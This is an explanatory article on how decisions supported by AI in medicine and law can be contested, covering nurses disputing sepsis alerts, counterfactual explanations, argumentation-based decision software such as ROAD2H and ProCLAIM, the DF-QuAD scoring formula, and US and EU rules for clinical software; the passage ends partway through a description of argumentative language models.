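# Contestable reasoning in AI decision support for medicine and law

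## What it means to contest a decision supported by AI

Hospitals, insurers, benefit offices and courts use software, usually called decision support, that recommends, scores or ranks options while a person or an organisation remains responsible for the decision. Contesting such a decision means objecting to it, or to the reasoning behind it, on stated grounds before someone or something able to revise it. The objection may come from a professional who has to act on a recommendation, or from the patient, claimant, applicant or defendant affected by the decision.

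Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a recommendation that a nurse had good reason to dispute. An elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure arrived at the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, and the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The protocol required immediate intravenous fluids after a sepsis flag, so the charge nurse told Adam Hart, a nurse helping out in the department, to start them. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, so a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. He explained this, but the charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. Euronews' earlier *As AI reshapes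 patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) reports that the patient received a slow infusion of fluids instead. Both accounts give the same reason for Hart's objection. The hospital would not comment on the case.

Hart could give a reason, and he found someone who would listen and could change the order. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis, was in a weaker position. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that she doubted a sepsis alert, could not see why the algorithm had raised it, and understood that overriding it would take a physician's approval. She drew the patient's blood, and the test came back negative. UC Davis replied that the protocol was a recommendation and that it disciplines nurses for an override only when they blatantly breach standards of care. The negative test does not show that the alert was a mistake, since any alarm for a deadly condition will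 sometimes go off when the condition is absent. Beebe's difficulty was that the alert came with no reasoning she could answer.

### Who decides and who objects

An automated decision is a decision about a person in which no human plays a meaningful part. Whether a system supports decisions or automates them depends more on how it is used than on what it is called. The Henderson hospital describes AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment, yet in Hart's case an alert triggered a protocol, the protocol became an order, and human judgment came back into the decision only after someone refused the order. The difference also matters legally because the right to contest in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

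A decision can be harder to contest when a human has the final say than when it is fully automated. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, restrict their analysis to full automation for this reason. A human may misuse a sound prediction or use discretion to make up for a bad one, so the objector has to understand both what the software produced and what the human did with it.

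A professional checking a recommendation is also in a different position from an affected person challenging an outcome. Hart could examine the patient, knew what a dialysis catheter meant, and spoke up before anyone had acted. An affected person usually hears of the decision afterwards, lacks expertise, and faces an institution that may prefer not to discover its own error. Some scholars therefore propose that representatives or groups contest decisions on such people's behalf, according to the literature survey in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi et al., 2024).

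Huang and Grote define contestability as the affected person having information she can use as a basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke a decision. The information must show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review. Evidence strong enough to overturn the decision is a higher standard, and if she had to meet it first, she would seldom get a review.

### Rules that hold until someone shows an exception

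Giving fluids quickly is a sensible rule for sepsis, and the patient in Henderson was an exception to it rather than proof that it is false. Such rules are defeasible, meaning that they hold until someone shows that an exception applies. Legal rules work the same way. A signed contract is binding unless one party signed under duress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out at a 1949 meeting of the Aristotelian Society that judges must allow for exceptional circumstances in which a principle does not apply, or applies only in a weakened form. The philosopher John Pollock, in a work also titled *Defeasible Reasoning*, traces the philosophical study of the subject to Hart's introduction of the term.

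Nobody can list all of a rule's exceptions in advance, and the fact that triggers one may be missing from the record. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health policy at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data that clinicians have, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. New information can therefore overturn a well-founded conclusion even when nobody has reasoned badly. In a mathematical proof, by contrast, adding a premise never invalidates a theorem.

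Computational argumentation, a branch of AI, represents this kind of reasoning formally. An argument is a claim together with the reasons for it, and further information can defeat the argument. One argument attacks another when it gives a reason against it, and supports another when it gives a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Pollock's distinction between two ways of defeating an inference. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises lead to the conclusion in the case at hand.

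Huang and Grote imagine a patient, Yaojun, whose case provides what amounts to an undercutting defeater. A hospital's model predicts that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. The usual reason for expecting a vegan diet to lead to fatigue therefore doesn't apply to him, although he could still become fatigued.

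Now take three arguments about a prescription:

- **A:** Give the patient drug X, because it treats her condition.
- **B:** Do not give her X, because she has a contraindication, a condition that makes the drug unsafe for her.
- **C:** She does not have the contraindication, because a newer test rules it out.

Argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. An argument stands when all its attackers have fallen, and falls when at least one attacker stands. Arguments with no attackers stand from the start, so the evaluation begins with them and moves on to the arguments they attack.

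| Arguments so far | C | B | A | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | stands | give X |
| A and B | – | stands | falls | withhold X |
| A, B and C | stands | falls | stands | give X |

C does not concern how well the drug works, but it restores the recommendation by removing the only objection to it. The rule requires all attacks on A to be answered. If the patient also takes a medicine that interacts with X, that is another attack on A, which the new test does not answer, so A fails again until somebody answers it. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a physician who does this by pointing out that the patient's genetic profile reduces the interaction risk, after which the software revises its recommendation.

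The rule only determines which arguments stand among those that people or software have entered. It cannot show that B is false or that someone has left an argument out, as happened with the catheter in Henderson. It also gives no verdict when two arguments attack each other and nothing else bears on them, because each would stand only if the other fell. Nor does it take account of support, so A would still fall to B even after another favourable trial of drug X. Quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks (QBAFs) account for support and differences in strength by giving each argument a score from 0 to 1.

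### The output, the reasoning and the model

An objector can aim at different things, and Leofante and colleagues separate them with a small example. A lender's software applies these rules:

- An applicant who is employed and has had no career breaks has continuous employment.
- An applicant with continuous employment gets the loan.
- An applicant without continuous employment does not get the loan.

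An employed applicant who has taken career breaks applies for a loan, and the software recommends refusal, treating the opening rule as the full definition of continuous employment. She can contest the output, the refusal itself, without any explanation, by insisting that she should have the loan whatever the reason was. If she learns that the breaks decided the matter, she can also argue, for instance, that her employer encouraged her to take them for training.

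She can also contest the reasoning in her case. Suppose her breaks were parental leave. She can then object that the software inferred "lacks continuous employment" from "has taken breaks", and that this inference works against people who take leave to look after a child. To make this objection, she has to see the inference. The explanation she is given must also be faithful, meaning that it states what determined the output. Otherwise, she will contest a rule that had no part in the refusal.

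Finally, someone can contest the whole model. A bank manager or regulator with no particular applicant in mind might read the rules and object that they define continuous employment too strictly, or that loans should not depend on it at all. They would need an explanation of how the model treats applicants in general.

A successful objection can affect one case or many. In local contestation, the lender could grant this one loan and leave its rules alone. In global contestation, it could write an exception for parental leave and training into the definition, so that later applicants benefit too. A single applicant's complaint about the reasoning can lead to either, but the lender can easily keep its rule by settling with whoever complains.

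### Why feature lists and advice give weak grounds

Few lenders use three readable rules. An applicant to a more complex system tends to get either a list of the features that counted most or a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in her circumstances that would have produced a different answer. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) groups the two together because both highlight some features and withhold others.

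A feature list for the loan applicant might read "career breaks". She learns which fact counted against her, but not that the software made the breaks part of a definition of continuous employment, or that the definition makes no allowance for parental leave. She would want to contest those points. Established practice in credit can be even vaguer. Barocas and colleagues cite official guidance on American credit notices that lets a creditor write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence", without explaining how or why the factor counted.

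Counterfactual explanations are more precise. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have received the loan had she earned £45,000. This helps someone who accepts the rule and wants to satisfy it next time. Huang and Grote call this aim recourse, which concerns a future decision, whereas contesting concerns a past one. "Without the career breaks you would have been approved" is of little use for contesting, because it takes for granted the rule that the applicant thinks is wrong. Counterfactuals of this kind also vary only what the model records. The software in the career-break example records breaks as present or absent, so no number of counterfactuals about its inputs could distinguish parental leave from any other gap.

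Many counterfactuals are true of the same refusal, and a decision-maker who picks which ones to disclose can choose only the harmless ones. Disclosing all of them takes a lot of work. Huang and Grote point out that "if you were white" and "if you were a man" might each make no difference to a job application while "if you were a white man" would, so a full check has to cover combinations. With ten suspect yes-or-no features, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

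Counterfactuals can still help people contest decisions. When the decision-maker may not use a feature such as race, "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough by itself. More often, the person also needs other evidence. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. Huang and Grote argue that his case needed the counterfactual that a better test score would have got him an interview, along with evidence that his illness explained the score and had little bearing on the work. They propose letting affected people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions, with help from a case worker. The number is limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private data from it.

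*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes mathematically how an explanation can reveal an error without showing that the contested decision is wrong. Suppose an applicant who was refused a loan receives a counterfactual explanation, which shows that the lender would accept someone almost identical to her. If the two deserve the same answer, one of the decisions is wrong, but perhaps the lender should have refused both. Another method, LIME, scores features by fitting a simple formula around one case. If its scores conflict with common sense, this establishes only that the model's probability estimate is off somewhere near that case, which need not make any decision wrong.

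Freiesleben and colleagues think three other kinds of evidence work better. The simplest is wrong data. If a bank refuses a mortgage because a clerical error inflated the applicant's debts, the quickest remedy is to show her the file. The second is disagreement among equally well-founded models. If 30 out of 100 such models would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse her, a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her, whichever answer is right. The third is overruling evidence, meaning facts that the model did not use, such as a student's drafts and version history when software flags her work as cheating. The dialysis catheter and the newer test in the drug example are also evidence of this kind.

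All of this holds decision-makers to their own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical objections aside, but the loan applicant may need to raise one. If career breaks predict missed repayments, refusing her the loan could be correct by the lender's standards, and her complaint would be that a lender should not count parental leave against anyone. To pursue that complaint, she needs to see the rule and have someone with the power to change it hear her objection.

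Views differ on how to make such challenges possible. Leofante and colleagues, like Vasileiou and colleagues, would build recommendations from explicit arguments, so that people can dispute a particular step and have the software recalculate the result. Others respond that a system's measured record over many cases is what justifies relying on it, even if nobody can follow its reasoning in a particular case. Advocates of simple models want a rule or formula short enough for people to read in full and dispute directly. On the procedural view, which Huang and Grote find in Alfrink and colleagues, protection comes from human intervention, through notices and through hearings and appeals in which someone must listen to the affected person and can change the decision.

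## Clinical decisions and the rules for clinical software

Most clinical guidelines cover one disease at a time, but many patients have several. A drug that one guideline recommends for the lungs may be risky for the heart, and then someone has to decide which consideration takes priority. Doctors can disagree about that even when both guidelines are sound.

### Treating two diseases at once

Domínguez, Prociuk and colleagues (2023), in *ROAD2H*, built software for such conflicts and tried it at a Serbian hospital. It helps lung specialists treat chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which narrows the airways, in people who may also have heart or kidney disease. Its recommendations come from GOLD, an international COPD guideline.

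The researchers' main example concerns two inhaled drugs that open the airways. A short-acting beta-agonist (SABA) relaxes the muscle around the airways but can also disturb the heart's rhythm. A short-acting muscarinic antagonist (SAMA) works through different receptors. Beta-agonists have roughly the opposite effect to beta-blockers, the heart drugs that can tighten the airways of someone with asthma.

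The software stores each recommendation as an action together with the effect that the guideline's authors expect from it:

| Recommendation | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Give a SABA | Mild airflow limitation stays mild |
| Give a SAMA | Mild airflow limitation stays mild |
| Beware of beta-agonists in patients with heart disease | They raise the risk of rhythm disturbances from low to high |
| Vaccinate patients over 64 against pneumococcus | The risk of pneumonia falls from high to low |

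A set of rules then compares these entries in pairs. The SABA and the SAMA have the same effect, so the software marks them as alternatives. The SABA recommendation and the heart warning contradict each other.

To deal with the contradiction, the software treats each recommendation as an assumption, which it adopts provisionally and gives up if an objection succeeds. Under two of the rules, assuming either the SABA recommendation or the warning creates an objection to the other. A further rule leads from the warning to the SAMA, because the SAMA is an alternative that the warning does not apply to.

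The objections apply in both directions, so neither side prevails. The software therefore finds the combinations of recommendations that don't conflict and offers each one as a care plan. Here the doctor chooses between two plans. Both include vaccination, but one follows the warning and uses the SAMA, while the other uses the SABA.

In principle, the patient's preferences and goals could break the tie. For a patient who fears heart trouble most, the SAMA plan would rank first. But Heliant, the company that supplies the hospital's records software, wanted a simpler screen and left the ranking of treatments out of this step, so the trial did not test preferences or goals. The underlying model also cannot yet represent doses or timing, so a doctor who thinks an occasional puff of a SABA is safe for this patient cannot enter that argument.

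Because Covid restrictions kept the researchers away from real patients, two clinicians wrote 20 fictional cases. Five lung specialists each worked through them, producing 99 usable records. The specialists agreed with the software's grading of symptoms 97 per cent of the time. In 71.7 per cent of the records they accepted at least one proposed care plan unchanged, and in another 27.3 per cent they accepted one after deselecting two recommendations with translation errors.

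Those figures come from a lenient test, because accepting any one of several plans counted as agreement. When the software ranked the drugs themselves, the specialists picked its first choice in only 31.3 per cent of cases and its second in 33.3 per cent. They also chose the plan at the top of the screen 72 per cent of the time, although the plans were in no particular order. They may have taken whatever came first, or they may have been confirming their own choice, since the top plan in the published example used the drug that the doctor had already ticked.

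The trial had no comparison group that worked without the software or without its explanations, so we cannot tell from it whether the explanations would help a doctor notice a bad plan. Every conflict in the trial arose within the GOLD guideline. Domínguez and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tried the method on several full guidelines at once, which is the problem doctors face when patients have several diseases.

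In interviews, one specialist complained that the software did not clearly separate short-acting from long-acting beta-agonists. Another wanted an option for inhaled steroids when a COPD patient also has asthma. Both were objecting to the shared rules, but the screen only let doctors deselect or combine recommendations for the current patient. A correction for later patients would have to go back to the experienced clinicians and knowledge engineers who write the rules, and writing rules takes them a good deal of time.

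### Whether a donor organ is usable

The doctors treating an organ donor know the organ's history, but the transplant unit that knows the potential recipient is usually at another hospital. If the donor's doctors decide alone, they may discard an organ that would have suited someone.

Suppose a donor died with a bacterial infection of the heart valves, and the donor's doctors argue that a kidney would carry the infection into the recipient. The transplant unit replies that penicillin would prevent this, but the intended recipient is allergic to penicillin. The reply therefore fails for her, though not for the next person on the list, and a different antibiotic might prevent the infection in her too. Whether the kidney is usable depends on who would receive it and what treatment would go with it.

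*Increasing Human-Organ Transplant Availability* (Tolchinsky et al., 2006) describes a research system for this kind of dispute, later known as ProCLAIM. Programs acting for the donor's hospital and the transplant units exchange arguments through a mediating program. The mediator offers templates for arguments and the critical questions that could defeat each one. For example, a proposal to give penicillin raises the question of whether the recipient tolerates it. The mediator also checks arguments against medical guidelines and past cases. A specialist's argument can prevail over a guideline if earlier transplants support it.

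ProCLAIM's templates make it less likely that someone leaves out an objection that doctors already know to be common, but they won't help with one that nobody has foreseen. Bad transplants are also easier to identify from past cases than bad refusals, because a transplant's success or failure is eventually known and can inform later disputes, while a discarded organ has no outcome.

Time also limits the exchange. A donor heart stays usable for only about four hours outside the body, so an objection that takes a day to settle comes too late.

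### A score without reasons

Most sepsis alerts come from statistical models rather than from an exchange of arguments. A model trained on past records turns a patient's measurements into a score, and the software raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A nurse who doubts the alert may have only the score to judge it by.

A clinician can conclude little from the score alone. Suppose 20 of 1,000 emergency patients have sepsis. The model flags 16 of them, but also flags 98 of the other 980, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Only 16 of the 114 alerts are therefore right, or about one in seven. A hospital might reasonably accept this, because missing sepsis can be fatal and a blood test is cheap. It would be much less reasonable to treat all 114 patients as if they had sepsis.

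A clinician could therefore object that a measurement is wrong or out of date, that the patient is unlike the people in the training records, or that the threshold is suitable for ordering a blood test but far too low for starting a treatment with its own risks. Adam Hart's objection in Henderson was different because it held whether or not the patient had sepsis. Even a perfect explanation of the score would not have mentioned the catheter if the model had no record of it.

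### What patients are owed

Medical law gives patients a say in their treatment even when they can't point to a mistake in the doctor's recommendation. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a diabetic woman whose obstetrician had not told her of a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. The court held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, and must discuss reasonable alternatives. A medically defensible recommendation can therefore be wrong for a patient who weighs the risks differently. If software ranks treatments using a fixed view of which outcomes matter most, the doctor needs to know that view to ask whether the patient shares it.

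The doctor must also meet the standard of care. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what he did, and since the House of Lords decided *Bolitho* in 1997, they also ask whether that opinion has a logical basis. Following the software's recommendation would be a weak defence for a doctor who had a clear reason to think it did not fit the patient.

Some software lets patients ask questions directly. In *EQRbot*, Castagna, Garton and colleagues (2023) imagine a pregnant patient, Frida, who has a fever and headache from Covid. A chatbot recommends paracetamol and names the guideline behind the advice. She can ask in her own words why she should trust that source. The chatbot compares the words in her question with a store of prepared explanations and returns the closest match.

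Frida can question the advice but can hardly contest it, because the chatbot only retrieves explanations and does not run the reasoning again. If she raises something that the stored information does not cover, or a conflict that takes medical expertise to resolve, she has to see her doctor, which is a sensible limit given what could go wrong.

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, ask what a patient would need to know in order to contest a diagnosis properly. They think that a bare right to say "I disagree" is empty. In their view she should be able to contest four aspects of the diagnosis, and for these they list thirteen items of information:

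| What she may contest | What she needs to know |
|---|---|
| The use of her data | Which types of data the system used; where they came from |
| Possible bias | What data the developers trained it on; who labelled those data; which biases they tested for |
| The quality of the diagnosis | How well the system performs; how anyone measured this; the key findings behind her diagnosis; the alternatives and their probabilities; what would lead to a reconsideration |
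| The division of labour | What the AI did; what the professionals did; who is responsible |

Ploug and Holm derive these rights from patients' existing interests in privacy, in avoiding harm and in not suffering discrimination. In their view, a doctor who used advice from an AI system must tell the patient so, but doesn't have to recite all thirteen items at every appointment. The rest must be available if the patient asks for it, and hospitals must train staff to help her understand it.

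Bias is the hardest of the four for one patient to detect. Ploug and Holm cite Obermeyer and colleagues, who studied a widely used algorithm and found that removing its racial bias would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. No patient could have learned this from her own file. If the general information gives some reason to suspect bias, Ploug and Holm would let a patient have her own case investigated, for instance by running the model again with altered details.

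They also claim that none of this makes a diagnostic system less accurate, because a patient does not need to follow every calculation and developers can therefore keep their most complex models. That is plausible for most of the list, which a developer could fill in from its own files. It is less clear for the key findings behind one diagnosis and the changes that would lead to a different one. These are a feature list and a counterfactual explanation. Both have weaknesses as grounds for a challenge, and a complex model does not automatically come with a faithful version of either.

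The list also doesn't require anyone to reconsider the diagnosis. The patient can learn from it who is responsible, and in ordinary medicine she can go to that person or seek a second opinion. Ploug and Holm assume that everyone involved is meant to act in her interest, but accept that stronger requirements may be needed where interests conflict, as they can when an insurer decides whether to pay.

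### The American test for unregulated software

American law classes most software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. Congress exempted some decision support software in 2016. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exemption. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA issued a new version of the guidance on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment. The agency replaced that version on 29 January.

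Software falls outside device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

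Criterion 4 comes closest to a legal requirement of contestability. FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating the software's purpose and inputs, describing in plain language how they built and tested it, and showing the professional the relevant facts about the patient while flagging any that are missing. In one of FDA's examples, software that lists treatments for kidney failure passes because it names the guideline it uses, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, and flags missing data.

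Another example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails because the doctor cannot find out exactly which information it takes from the patient's record, whether the training cases resemble her patients, or which variables influenced the recommendation. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but that doesn't make up for the missing information.

The standard is still fairly modest. Developers may use machine learning, and a summary of their general approach can be enough. FDA says it helps to show how the logic applied to the particular patient, but the mammogram example suggests that naming the key variables would do much to meet the standard. A doctor could then learn that breast density affected the result, but not how it did so or what could outweigh it. The loan applicant whose explanation read "career breaks" had the same problem.

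The exemption does not cover software for urgent decisions. In FDA's view, a professional in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. People under time pressure are also more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, whatever explanation comes with it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not said when a decision counts as time-critical. In the agency's examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke may go unregulated, but the same software predicting one within 24 hours may not.

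The FDA has become more lenient about software that gives only one answer. Unregulated software previously had to offer a list of options, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A list at least reminds a doctor that there are alternatives, as the competing care plans in the Serbian trial did. With a single answer, she has to think of them herself, and whether only one option is appropriate may itself be disputed.

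Software that explains guidelines tends to qualify for exemption under these rules. FDA's examples of exempt functions include a warning that a patient with asthma should not receive a non-selective beta-blocker, which is nearly the reverse of the Serbian example. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers is not exempt, so a chatbot like Frida's would be a device, although FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software.

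The exemption gives developers a reason to disclose how their software reaches its recommendations, because doing so can spare them device regulation. When disclosure is impossible or clinicians have no time to use it, the law relies instead on the agency's oversight of safety and effectiveness. That makes sense for a sepsis alarm, but regulating the alarm as a device does not make it easier for a nurse to challenge. Neither disclosure nor device regulation requires anyone to reconsider a recommendation when a patient objects.

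### Information about predictive tools in health records

Doctors and nurses usually meet predictive tools inside the electronic health record, and the United States has had separate rules for tools used there. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for records software, revised its requirements for decision support in the HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024 (ONC, 2024). The rule required developers to provide "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supplied, which described how they had designed and tested each one. People often call this information a model card.

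The rule applied widely, since certified software supports the care provided by more than 96 per cent of hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based physicians, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. The government wanted clinicians to have a consistent minimum of information to judge whether a tool was fair, valid, effective and safe.

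It has now repealed the requirement, as it proposed in December 2025 in a deregulation package called HTI-5. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the official reasons were that nobody had shown the model cards to be clinically useful and that the White House wanted less regulation of AI. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked the government to keep the requirement, in one of more than 6,400 comments.

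The final rule of 28 October 2026 is much narrower than the proposal, removing 14 certification criteria instead of 34, but it still eliminates the model cards. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that the rule drops all source-attribute requirements, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, and some provisions follow on 1 January 2027. Developers may still owe hospitals information under their contracts, and National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises them to check FDA requirements and anti-discrimination law as well.

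How much this matters depends on who would have used the information. A model card describes a tool in general and would not have explained why an alert had gone off for Melissa Beebe's patient, so a bedside nurse loses little. A hospital deciding whether to buy or keep a tool loses more, as does anyone investigating bias, because the cards gave them several of the items on Ploug and Holm's list in a standard form. The lack of evidence that the cards improved care is a fair point against them, but the requirement had existed for less than two years when the government proposed to abolish it, which left little time for such evidence to appear.

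### European device law

The EU has no exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it checks prescriptions against a patient's data for contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even though it does not act directly on the body. The FDA would leave much of this checking unregulated.

Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the risk class of decision software depends on the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent body must assess the device or its maker's quality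 system before the device goes on sale. Manufacturers must evaluate the clinical evidence, manage risks, give users instructions that cover the device's purpose and limits, and keep monitoring the device after it goes on sale. A readable set of rules and an opaque model can be in the same class if their mistakes would be equally dangerous.

The AI Act builds on this scheme. As adopted in 2024, it treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that requires an independent assessment under device law. Most AI for diagnosis or treatment would be high-risk under this test. The manufacturer must then meet additional requirements on training data and record-keeping, and must design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output and decide to disregard it. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties.

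The duty on oversight would give doctors and nurses something that device law does not clearly provide. Patients gain less, since the Act's right to an explanation of certain decisions does not cover AI that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. A patient who wants to challenge a recommendation from such a device has to rely on data protection law or her own country's medical law.

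## The case for decision support built from arguments

Disclosure rules can give a doctor more information about a piece of software, but the software will keep making the same recommendation however good her objection is. Leofante and colleagues think the problem is that developers build most AI systems to produce an output, and sometimes an explanation, but not to accept a reply.

### What a contestable system needs

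Leofante and colleagues argue that a contestable system needs four things. It must explain its output or its reasoning. The objector must have grounds, meaning a reason that the system can assess. The two sides need a way to interact, because an answer often prompts another question. The fourth requirement is redress, meaning that the system must be able to revise its decision-making when an objection succeeds. Leofante and colleagues find current explanation methods inadequate, partly because someone who receives a counterfactual explanation can't ask a follow-up question.

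They argue that computational argumentation is "ideally and uniquely suited" to supplying all four. In the drug X example, arguments A, B and C and the attacks between them are themselves the explanation of the recommendation. A doctor who knows of a contraindication can add it directly as B, an attack on A, because her grounds take the same form as the software's reasons. Researchers have worked out rules for dialogues in which people or programs exchange such arguments. For redress, the software adds the objection and recalculates.

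"Uniquely" is too strong. The lender with three readable rules could also have added an exception for parental leave without a theory of argument. Leofante and colleagues accept that other formal methods can help, such as mathematical checks that a model behaves correctly. They also had no complete system to show in 2024, and they expected that combining the partial solutions from separate projects would take considerable engineering.

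### Evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, objects to software that leads with a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, calls the usual design "recommend and defend", meaning that the software gives an answer and then explains why it is correct. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller instead proposes "evaluative AI", which would help people test hypotheses by showing them the evidence for and against each plausible diagnosis or treatment and leaving the decision to them.

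With such a tool, Melissa Beebe would have seen which of her patient's measurements were evidence for sepsis and which were evidence against it, so she would have had specific reasons to answer. The hope is that having to weigh the evidence will keep people from accepting a recommendation too readily or dismissing it without thinking. In the experiments reported in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), people decided more accurately when they saw evidence on both sides than when they were given a recommendation, though they were slightly more likely to ignore good advice.

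But weighing evidence takes effort, and many people would rather have an answer. The clinical case study recommends the approach for important decisions when people have time to explore their options. Miller himself accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. An insurer with thousands of routine requests might reasonably prefer recommendations, and so might a nurse whose patient's blood pressure is dropping fast.

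Miller's proposal fits easily with argumentation, though it does not depend on it. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) sketch a three-layer graph in which symptoms and test results support or attack diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. When everything in the graph starts with a neutral score, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40 and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, comes last at 0.31. The medical content is only illustrative. Yin, Miller and colleagues say that such a ranking is not a final decision, but doctors may still treat the top entry as one, as the specialists in the Serbian trial of ROAD2H may have done.

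### How arguments become a score

To rank options, the software must turn arguments into numbers. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) consists of a set of arguments, the attacks and supports between them, and a base score for each argument. The base score, from 0 to 1, expresses how strong the argument is before its attackers and supporters are counted. A formula called a gradual semantics then calculates each argument's final strength, starting with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports.

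DF-QuAD, published by Antonio Rago and colleagues in 2016, is one such formula. It first combines an argument's supporters, with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, into a single number:

s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

It combines the attackers into a number *a* in the same way, and either number is 0 if there are no arguments on that side. The final strength of an argument with base score *b* is then:

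- *b*, if s = a
- b + (1 − b)(s − a), if support is stronger
- b − b(a − s), if attack is stronger

Stronger support moves the score part of the way from *b* towards 1, and stronger attack moves it part of the way towards 0.

In this example, a treatment has a base score of 0.5, two supporters with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, and one attacker with a strength of 0.7. The supporters have a combined strength of 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. Support exceeds attack by 0.1, so the treatment scores 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55. The table shows how two changes would affect this score.

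| Situation | Combined support | Combined attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Someone raises the attacker to 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| The attacker stays at 0.7, but a new argument of strength 0.5 attacks it | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.725 |

If the software recommends any option that scores above 0.5, raising the attacking argument's score reverses the recommendation. The last row uses graded scores to represent the earlier example, in which a newer test ruled out the contraindication to drug X.

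Unlike the simpler rule for drug X, DF-QuAD counts favourable evidence, which is sensible when a doctor is weighing moderate benefits against moderate risks but less so for an absolute contraindication. Even an attacker with the maximum strength of 1 would lower this treatment's score only to 0.4, because the two supporters still count in its favour. Designers who want a contraindication to rule out a drug have to remove the supporting arguments as well, or add a separate rule.

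The formula also treats every argument as a separate reason. If the 0.6 supporting argument appears twice in different words, combined support rises to 0.92 and the score to 0.61, even though the repetition adds no new information. Someone has to catch such repetitions. Other formulas would combine the same numbers differently.

### Letting a language model write the arguments

Writing the arguments by hand, as experts did for ROAD2H, is slow. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, give it to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They call the result an argumentative LLM. It takes a claim and decides whether it is true:

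1. The LLM writes an argument for the claim and an argument against it. It can go on to write arguments for and against those.
2. The LLM gives each argument a base score.
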